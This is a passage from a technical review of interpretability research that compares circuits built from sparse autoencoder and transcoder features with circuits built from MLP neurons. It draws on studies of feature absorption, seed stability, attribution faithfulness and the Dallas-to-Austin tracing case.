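where f(k) is the vector of feature activations at layer k. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, adopted CLTs because models often amplify the same concept over many layers, which makes circuits long and repetitive. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed these into features at layer 1. In an example graph about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

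But the shorter path may leave out part of the model's computation. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the model does this, the CLT doesn't show it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT has a different causal structure from the model it imitates.

A CLT is also far from a perfect substitute for the MLPs. When the largest one for their 18-layer model, with 10 million features, replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The original model got these prompts right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so they were harder than average. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the missing part of each MLP output as an "error node". They also freeze the attention weights and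 the rescaling step, much as RelP does, so that each feature's score is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the model, but nobody knows what the error nodes represent. In one example, they could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the input tokens with a CLT, but only 37 per cent with ordinary transcoders. In both cases, the rest started at error nodes.

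As with RelP, freezing the attention weights hides why the model moved information from one token to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention weights. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, several groups have re-implemented circuit tracing, and the first release of the open-source Circuit Tracer library used ordinary per-layer transcoders.

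### Errors, splitting, absorption and seeds

The reconstruction error would matter less if it were random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it is by trying to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they could predict about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of the variation in its size. Some of the predictable part probably consists of concepts the SAE hasn't learned yet, in which case a wider SAE would help. But in the middle layers, the part they couldn't predict stayed about the same size when they used wider SAEs at a fixed L0. If that trend continues, some of the error will remain at any width.

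Attribution can give the reconstruction error a score, as Marks and colleagues did in their circuits, but the score doesn't show what the error means. Neurons leave no such error, because their contributions, plus a constant in some models, add up exactly to the MLP's output.

Another difficulty is that the number of features for a concept depends on the width of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues looked for features that respond to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. They call this feature splitting, and it can be informative. Of the three features, one preferred letters, one preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers hadn't thought to look for. But splitting makes it hard to compare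 the sizes of circuits, since a wider dictionary can turn one important unit into several less important ones.

Splitting can also make a feature miss some cases it should detect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its detections are right with how many S words it finds, was 0.81 out of 1, but it never fired on the word "short". A separate "short" feature fired instead. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the "short" feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling answer.

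The sparsity penalty can leave a feature inactive on a word it describes. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. With a separate feature for each direction, both features have an activation of 1 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The JumpReLU penalty is also lower for the single feature, because one feature is active instead of two. Both solutions reconstruct the vector perfectly, so training favours the single feature, which leaves "starts with S" inactive on "short".

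Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept could occur only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader concept into the narrower one. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on a real language model, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. So the absence of a feature is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

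The features an SAE finds also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in these weights. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too, where 1 means identical directions. For an SAE with a width of about 131,000, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. For a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 per cent. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. SAEs that used ReLU with L1 shared more features than TopK SAEs did.

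These figures may exaggerate the practical problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds account for most of an SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. They aren't pure noise, though, because two SAEs may find the same plane in the activation space but describe it with different pairs of directions. If these results hold, a researcher who looks only at the features with the largest effects will get more consistent results than the 30 per cent suggests. The exact list could still change with the seed, whereas a model's neurons don't depend on a second training run.

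### Why features still need attribution

The SAE's loss contains no term for the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues regard this as useful because it lets them use a feature's effect on the output as an independent check. But it also means that researchers still need attribution. To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues had to use integrated gradients, an attribution method, to identify which feature was representing "starts with S" in place of the usual one.

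Many researchers still choose features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. This can fail even with unlimited data. If two features always fire together and the model uses only one of them, both will correlate equally well with the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this and measures how much it matters in practice. The paper tests SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, including factual recall, arithmetic and antonyms, using 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them.

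In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by a standard discovery method barely changed the probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. A gradient from a single backward pass came close to predicting both results. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so the wider comparison is better evidence. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's activity, was right in 17 to 35 per cent.

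The probe scored worse than guessing partly because it only takes in the feature's activity at the last token. It therefore predicts no effect for a feature that fires only at earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. Probes that averaged over all the tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects. The gradient was accurate when Guo and colleagues steered a feature (added to its activation) by small amounts, and fairly accurate up to the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that level, it was off by more than half for most features.

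Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained two classifiers to tell positive from negative movie reviews in SST-2, a standard dataset, using the features of a 32,768-feature SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They scored the features with three attribution methods: IG, gradient times input, and SHAP. SHAP, which comes from game theory, averages a feature's contribution over possible combinations of the other features. They then ablated or steered the features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

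For the more complex classifier, which used 116 features, the rankings from the three methods agreed fairly well with each other, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the steering effect were much lower, at about 0.28 for SHAP and IG and 0.20 for gradient times input, and the 0.20 was not statistically significant. None of the methods reliably predicted the direction of the effect. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features that matter.

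The study is a weaker test of attribution than it appears, because it scores features by their importance to the classifier but then intervenes on the language model. GPT-2 may not predict the next word using the same features that the classifier uses on a review. Guo and colleagues ran their gradients through the language model itself, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested only one model, one layer and one task.

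Attribution scores were worse at detecting the effects of removing sentiment from a sentence than of adding it, a weakness that could affect other uses of attribution. When a clause with a clear sentiment was added to a neutral sentence, the scores could pick out the features whose activity had changed, with an AUROC of 0.79 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When a sentence's only sentiment word was deleted, the AUROC was 0.52. This may be because a deletion causes small changes in many features, none large enough to detect.

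Even a gradient through the right model can give a wrong prediction if an ablation changes which features the SAE selects. In the earlier example with k = 1, suppose that ablating a feature in the previous layer changes x from (2, 2.5) to (0.8, 2.8). The third feature's score falls from 3.2 to 2.72, while the second's rises from 2.5 to 2.8, so the SAE selects the second feature instead of the third. The third feature's activation drops from 3.2 to 0, and the second's rises from 0 to 2.8. A standard attribution graph treats the set of active features as fixed, so it predicts only that the third feature's activation will fall to 2.72.

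This happens often in real TopK SAEs. In five public pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, Li found that ablating one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Li's solution, the margin graph, uses the gradient to predict every feature's new score and then applies the TopK rule again. For one pair in Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. On a ReLU pair, whose activations change continuously with their inputs, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. Neuron activations also change continuously.

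But the margin graph was worse than the standard one at predicting what the model would do. Li put the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. This happened because switching features on and off exaggerates the change in the underlying vector. In the toy example, x moves by about 1.24, but its reconstruction moves by 1.93. In the real SAEs, the features that switched on or off typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own. The reconstruction error normally shifts to cancel the excess, but Li's test held it fixed. A graph can therefore correctly predict which features will turn on and still mispredict the model's answer, because part of the effect is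 in the error term.

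## Are circuits of neurons as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features?

Early evidence strongly suggested that circuits of neurons are not as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features. When Marks and colleagues traced how models choose between singular and plural verbs, about 100 SAE features explained most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. In Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, the corresponding figures were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few features eliminated either model's preference for the correct verb, but doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

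But these "neurons" were coordinates of the layers' outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues got a very different answer when they used the MLP's hidden units.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Both teams grade a circuit C with two fractions:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

In the verb tests, m is the average preference for the correct verb, measured as its logit minus the logit of the wrong form. m(M) is the value for the full model, and m(∅) is the value with every unit ablated. Researchers compute m(C) by ablating everything outside the circuit, and m(M∖C) by ablating only the circuit.

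Suppose the full model prefers the correct verb by 4 logits, and by 0.5 with every unit ablated. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. If ablating the circuit leaves a preference of 1.2, its completeness is 0.7/3.5, or 0.2. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Completeness detects backup units that a circuit leaves out. In the earlier toy network, either of the two neurons can keep the output at 1 without the other, so a circuit containing just one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But ablating that circuit leaves the output at 1, so its completeness is also 1, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

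Both teams ablated a unit by setting it to its average over the dataset. The unit then still contributes whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and loses only what varies between them. A small circuit here can therefore distinguish a singular subject from a plural one, but the model needs many more units to produce a verb at all.

The first comparison was also biased towards features. Marks and colleagues included the SAE's reconstruction error as a node in the circuit, and they warned that one error node can't fairly be compared with one neuron, because the error node is an entire vector. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the feature circuits lost much of their ability to reproduce the behaviour. Removing the error nodes from the attention and MLP layers reduced that ability less.

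### Rerunning the test with hidden units

Arora and colleagues used the same kinds of sentences, but on Llama 3.1 8B. Each example is a pair of texts that differ in the number of one noun, so that the correct verb changes:

| Template | First text and verb | Second text and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents / are | The parent / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers / like | The athlete that the manager / likes |
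| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like / does | The athletes that the managers like / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars / have | The secretary near the cars / has |

The last two templates are harder because another noun stands between the subject and its verb.

For each template, the team averaged each unit's attribution scores over 300 training pairs and put the highest-scoring units in the circuit. They then measured the faithfulness and completeness of circuits of many sizes on 40 new pairs. They counted the same neuron at two different tokens as two units. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, which gives about 459,000 candidate units at each token.

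They compared the hidden units with the plain coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream, and with SAE features for the same three places. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and each had eight times as many features as its input has dimensions. As in the earlier study, the circuit could include an SAE's error if the error's score was high enough.

With integrated gradients (IG) as the score, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but slightly larger than circuits of SAE features.

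Changing the score from IG to RelP closed the remaining gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also helped the SAEs on the MLP outputs a little, but not the SAEs on the residual stream. Both bases were tested with both scores, so the result doesn't come from giving neurons the better method. If anything, the error nodes again gave the SAEs an advantage.

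The distribution of scores helps explain why so few neurons are enough. Hidden units had a wider spread of scores than the other representations, with more extreme values, so the top few hundred captured more of the total effect. These units came from layers throughout the model, whereas the highest-scoring MLP output coordinates were nearly all in the last two layers. This suggests that a circuit made from MLP output coordinates would mostly show the end of the computation.

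The neurons in the circuit also have recognisable functions. In "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and track whether the noun is plural. One of them, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the last token before the verb, the important neurons are in very late layers and track the form of the coming verb. One in layer 29 fires before forms of "be" in English, Dutch and Italian. Marks and colleagues had found a similar sequence in their feature circuits, where some features detect the subject's number and later ones promote the matching verb form. Their circuits also contained features that detect the start or end of the phrase between the subject and the verb.

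The neuron circuit leaves out the attention layers. Arora and colleagues ablated one kind of unit at a time, so the attention layers kept running while they ablated MLP neurons. Only attention can move information between tokens in a transformer, so it must carry the information that "secretaries" is plural forward to "cars". The 200 neurons account for the MLPs' share of the behaviour, and a full explanation would also need the attention heads.

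### Single texts, other models and connections

Arora and colleagues also computed unpaired scores from the original texts alone, but still tested the circuits on the preference for one verb form over the other. Hidden units again needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, including SAE features, and RelP again beat IG. This held whether they ablated units by setting them to their average or to zero.

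The team also tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs from Google. In the 2B model, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Marks and colleagues had reported a gap of about the same size between features and neurons in that model, although their circuits also included attention and residual stream units. The hidden units came close to the SAEs but did not clearly match them. Widening the SAEs from about 16,000 to 65,000 features in the 2B model made little difference to the size of their circuits.

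The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team removed the weakest connections and measured how much of the behaviour remained. Their best method reached a faithfulness of just over 0.8 with about 100,000 connections, or around 100 per neuron, so even a circuit with few neurons can have too many connections for anyone to trace by eye.

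### From Dallas to Austin

Verb agreement takes little reasoning, so Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question that seems to need two steps: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

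They kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five leading answers. This left 257 neurons. A language model had already written a short description of what activates each one, and the researchers used these descriptions to choose 23 neurons by hand and sort them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
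| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

The order of the layers roughly fits the two-step account, with Dallas first, then Texas, then the capital. But some of the labels fit only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un".

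In the steering test described earlier, every group except "state" could change the leading answer, and the changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. This shows that the neurons can steer the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much each group contributes when the model runs normally. The researchers chose one multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, and multiplying an activation by 4 or −4 may push it to a value it never reaches in ordinary text.

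The most convincing result concerns a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8,079 in layer 23. The paper labels it L23/N8079− because its negative activations are the relevant ones. Its description is about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation on 50 questions about different cities, this time using only factors from 0 to 2. In most of the questions, this alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

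This result is evidence against the view that single neurons are too muddled to be worth studying, because the neuron's effect matches its description across many questions. The result also supports the two-step account, since it's not obvious why a model that went straight from Dallas to Austin would output "Texas" instead. However, the researchers picked this neuron because it had the highest score in its group, so the result doesn't show how a typical neuron behaves.

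### The same question with a cross-layer transcoder

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had already traced this question in 2025 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), and their features fell into the same six groups. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main finding in Gemma 2 2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They also labelled and grouped the features by hand and found a Texas group between Dallas and Austin.

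Their test of the Texas group was more demanding. They first traced a question about Oakland to find features for California. Then, on the Dallas question, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength. Sacramento replaced Austin as the model's leading answer, at 30 per cent, and Austin fell from 44 per cent to 9 per cent.

The swap let Hanna and colleagues predict the specific new answer. Arora and colleagues only rescaled neurons that were already active, so they could predict that the model would name another capital but not which one. In principle, a swap would work just as well with neurons. Hanna and colleagues also made very large changes to the features and limited them to layers 16 to 21, so their experiment has the same weakness about unusual activations.

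The two circuits differ in model, prompt and cut-off, so comparing the number of units would mean little. Both include the intermediate step. Arora and colleagues found it without a trained dictionary, which researchers had good reason to think was necessary.

### Addition, opposites and guesses about the user

Addition is a cleaner test because the right label for every problem is known in advance. Arora and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and checked whether a neuron's attribution score could separate the sums ending in a given digit, such as 7, from the rest. For every final digit, they found at least one neuron that could, with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. (An AUROC near 0 means the score separates the two sets as well as one near 1 does, but in the opposite direction.) The best neuron for sums ending in 1 had an AUROC of 0.999.

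The search covered hundreds of thousands of neurons, so some strong matches could be due to chance. To check this, the researchers also looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, 7 or 9, which has no obvious use in base-ten addition. The AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the final-digit neurons. The researchers also found neurons for the tens digit, but their patterns were noisier, and they may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

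Using CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues had found features for final digits and for approximate size, as well as "lookup table" features, which respond to a combination such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. The lookup table features explain how the model gets from the two numbers to the final digit of the sum. Arora and colleagues didn't report looking for neurons like these, so they reproduced the results of the calculation more fully than the steps leading to them.

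They had mixed success on two other tasks. When they asked for the opposites of six words in nine languages, hundreds of neurons tracked the language, and tens tracked the word or the quality it describes, such as temperature. No single neuron stood for "opposite" on every prompt. On prompts where the model had to guess a user's gender from a remark about their habits, some neurons separated the answers almost perfectly. But the model didn't store its guess at a fixed token, which makes it harder to find in a conversation where nobody asks for it.

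### How far the result reaches

Only the verb agreement task included a measured comparison with SAE features. The Dallas, addition and language studies show that attribution can find meaningful neurons, but they don't show whether neuron circuits are as small and faithful as feature circuits.

Verb agreement may also be an easy case for neurons. Almost every English sentence in the training data depends on whether something is singular or plural, so a model would benefit from dedicating neurons to that distinction. The superposition hypothesis predicts that rare concepts share neurons the most. If the hypothesis is right, some of the gap between neuron and SAE circuits could return in tests on obscure facts or unusual situations. The test sentences were also short and built from templates, so each word played the same role every time. Results on ordinary text would be more persuasive.

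The main comparison used one collection of SAEs, and the Gemma tests added a second. Dictionary width mattered little in the Gemma tests, but SAEs trained in other ways might produce smaller circuits. The agreement tests didn't include transcoders, which is a significant gap because much of the recent work on circuits uses them instead of SAEs.

Human judgement also shaped the circuits in the case studies. Arora and colleagues narrowed 257 neurons to 23 by keeping those with "particularly meaningful descriptions", which makes the circuit look more interpretable than it is. They tested the 23 neurons by steering but didn't measure how faithful they are as a circuit, so the other 234 may account for much of the behaviour.

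The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand before they started. These neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many tokens, and the researchers judged that neurons that are always active are not very informative about a particular task. Excluding them is a reasonable way to make a circuit easier to read, but seven of the 12 appear in the researchers' own results for the gender task, each with an average score of about 3 to 14 per cent of the output. Their scores also differed between non-binary users and the rest, with AUROCs between 0.005 and 0.14. These seven neurons therefore matter for the output, and their contributions may be less uniform than the reason for excluding them suggests.

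A circuit that is small compared with the model can still be too large to read. Arora and colleagues name this as a main limitation, and they have since built a system that groups and describes the neurons automatically. Circuits of features have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues report that their graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after pruning, and that understanding one takes considerable time and effort.

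### Why another comparison favoured transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues also compared neurons with transcoders. They set every neuron with an activation below a cut-off to zero, then varied the cut-off and measured how well the remaining neurons reproduced the MLP outputs, how many were active per token, and how easily a language model could interpret them. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did best, followed by ordinary transcoders, and both did much better than the neurons at every cut-off.

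They had found that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations, so for the comparison of attribution graphs they set the cut-off roughly where the remaining neurons were as easy to interpret as the features in their smallest dictionaries. The graphs made from these neurons were again worse than those made from features.

Arora and colleagues criticise this baseline for selecting neurons by activation rather than attribution. Ameisen and colleagues did trace connections among the neurons that passed the activation cut-off, but the cut-off may already have removed weakly active neurons with a large influence on the output.

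A cut-off of this kind could do even more harm in a model with gated neurons because, taken literally, it removes every negative activation, however large. Of the 23 neurons that Arora and colleagues chose for the Dallas question, 13 contribute through negative activations, including L23/N8079.

The reply is good, but the baseline is still useful, because the two teams set different requirements. A transcoder has to imitate the MLP on any text, with a limited number of active features, before a researcher has picked an output to explain. Keeping only the most active neurons is a fair, if crude, counterpart to that. Arora and colleagues choose their 200 neurons after they know the task, and judge them only on that task. It could easily be true that a few hundred neurons determine the form of a verb and that no small set of active neurons can replace the whole MLP on every text.

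Selecting by attribution is the more relevant test for circuit tracing, which aims to explain a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers can replace CLT features with MLP neurons, leave the rest of their method unchanged, and still learn something useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who have since compared transcoders with replacement models built from pruned neurons, see the new results as a reason to ask whether circuit analysis needs transcoders at all.

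## How much of a trained dictionary is already in the neurons?

A transcoder's training objective doesn't involve the MLP's neurons, so the transcoder could learn new units or relearn the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found some of each. A small part of each dictionary closely matches single neurons, and in later layers that part often accounts for more than half of all feature activity. What the other features represent is much less clear.

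### Turning one neuron into two units

A transcoder feature has one encoder direction, but a gated neuron has two sets of input weights, gate_i and up_i. To compare them, Shabalin and Piotrowski needed a single input direction for each neuron. Write g for gate_i · x and u for up_i · x. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to g × u, which we can rewrite as

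g × u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

The first square is larger when u is positive, and the second is larger when u is negative. In the earlier example, g is 2 and u is 3, so the squares contribute 6.25 and −0.25, for a total of 6 (the exact activation is 5.3). With u = −3, they contribute 0.25 and −6.25. So strong positive activations depend mainly on the direction up_i + gate_i, and strong negative ones on up_i − gate_i.

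Shabalin and Piotrowski derived the same two directions from the neuron's gradient. They treat each neuron as two units, one with encoder up_i + gate_i and decoder down_i, and the other with encoder up_i − gate_i and decoder −down_i. This approximation works only for strong activations. To make the neurons as sparse as a transcoder, they keep the k strongest activations at each token in each layer, usually with k between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero.

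### How common are neuron features?

A transcoder feature is called a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity to those of the same neuron. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Two random directions in the 2,560-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches aren't due to chance. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a separate cluster, with few features between them and the rest.

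Even so, "copy" is a slight exaggeration. At a similarity of 0.7, only about half of a direction's squared length lies along the neuron's direction. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features typically fired about a third as often as their neurons did, so they responded to only some of the contexts that activated those neurons.

The table gives neuron features' share of all feature activations for some of the transcoders. The dictionary column uses the same layer and threshold as the next column.

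| Model | Share of dictionary | Activations, two thirds of the way up (threshold 0.6) | Activations, first half of layers (0.7) | Activations, second half of layers (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
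| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% | 10% | 25% |

Neuron features fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other features, so they make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski's main result is that they account for over half of activations in late layers. With a threshold of 0.6, this is true of 10 of the 13 transcoders at two thirds of the model's depth, but with a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of the layers, it is true of only 7. In Gemma 3 4B, the share rises from almost nothing in the first layers to over 50 per cent around the middle. The Qwen models follow this pattern less closely.

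The trend with model size in the Gemma family is also weaker than it first appears. With the stricter threshold, the share of activations no longer rises steadily with size. The share of the dictionary still rises, but Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the larger models having more neurons to copy. Each dictionary has 262,144 features, while the number of neurons per layer grows from 6,912 in the smallest model to 21,504 in the largest.

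They also trained their own transcoders of different widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, 78 per cent of the layer's neurons had at least one feature with a matching decoder. This rose to 93 per cent with 256,000 features and stayed there with a million. These figures count decoder matches alone, so they overstate how many neurons have a full match. In the widest dictionary, only about 11,500 features matched in both encoder and decoder, compared with 20,480 units in the layer after splitting each neuron by sign.

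SAEs trained on an MLP's output also relearn some of its neurons. Such an SAE doesn't receive the MLP's input, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared both its encoder and its decoder with the neurons' output vectors. They found that 4.4 per cent of the features matched a neuron at a looser threshold of 0.5, and that these features made up 19 per cent of activations.

Neuron features are also common in circuits. In attribution graphs, they made up about 40 per cent or more of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers for nearly every transcoder tested, and at most a third of those in the first third of the layers. Some are features that researchers had already studied with transcoders. For example, language models track how many characters they have written on a line to predict line breaks. Of the eight clearest features for this in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven each responded to nearly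 the same positions as a single neuron.

### Is the rest of the dictionary real?

If the features that don't match neurons describe something the MLP does, they should help explain how its output responds to its input. One way to measure this is with the Jacobian, a matrix J that gives the change in a layer's output for any small change δ in its input:

change in output ≈ J δ

The Jacobian of a transcoder is a sum over its active features:

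J = Σ (decoder direction) × (encoder direction)ᵀ

The MLP's Jacobian is a similar sum over its neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two matrices by treating each as one long list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while the remaining features alone gave about 0.05. In late layers, keeping the same number of the MLP's own neurons gave a better match than the transcoder did.

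Features that combine several neurons can also score well on this test. Suppose two neurons are equally active and their input and output directions are all perpendicular. A feature that averages their encoders and averages their decoders then matches the Jacobian just as well as a copy of either neuron. The low score therefore suggests that most of the other features aren't simple mixtures of the neurons active at that token. However, the Jacobian only describes very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether larger interventions give the same result. They also did this breakdown only for JumpReLU transcoders.

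A second test is whether the same features appear when the transcoder is retrained from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose found that SAE features often don't reappear. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted shared features using the same similarity threshold of 0.7.

| Dictionary width | Shared between runs | Neuron features | Both | Activations from shared features |
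|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65k | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

At every dictionary width, around 90 per cent of neuron features reappear across runs. For the other features, the share falls from about 9 per cent in the narrowest dictionary to about 1 per cent in the widest. Making the dictionary 32 times wider slightly more than doubles the number of shared features, so most of the added features are specific to one run.

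But JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. One with 262,000 features had about 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 that reappeared in another run, so at least 54,000 were stable without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this but don't investigate what those features represent. The finding is a serious exception to their claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP, especially since most of the public transcoders they studied use JumpReLU.

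Features can also recur across training runs where there are no neurons to copy. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, and the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though they compared only the decoders, which makes a match easier.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how far each feature's encoder had moved from its random starting direction. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the typical neuron feature ended up almost perpendicular to its starting direction. The other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs, and many had barely moved. This suggests that the random starting weights partly determine what those features respond to. But in the one JumpReLU run with saved starting weights, most of the features that ever fired had moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

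When the encoders of a 256,000-feature transcoder started at neuron directions instead, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent. The decoders started at zero, but 93 per cent of them also ended up that close to a neuron. In a comparable pair of transcoders, this starting point made FVU only slightly worse, at 0.209 compared with 0.195. Very different dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the same MLP about equally well, so we can't use reconstruction quality to decide which of them describes the model's own units. The number of neuron features in a dictionary also depends partly on where its training started.

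### Better predictions, worse reconstructions

A transcoder's features could still be more useful than neurons even if their directions are somewhat arbitrary. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLPs with either transcoders or pruned neurons. They measured the reconstruction error with FVU, and the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t)), summed over the tokens t in the vocabulary

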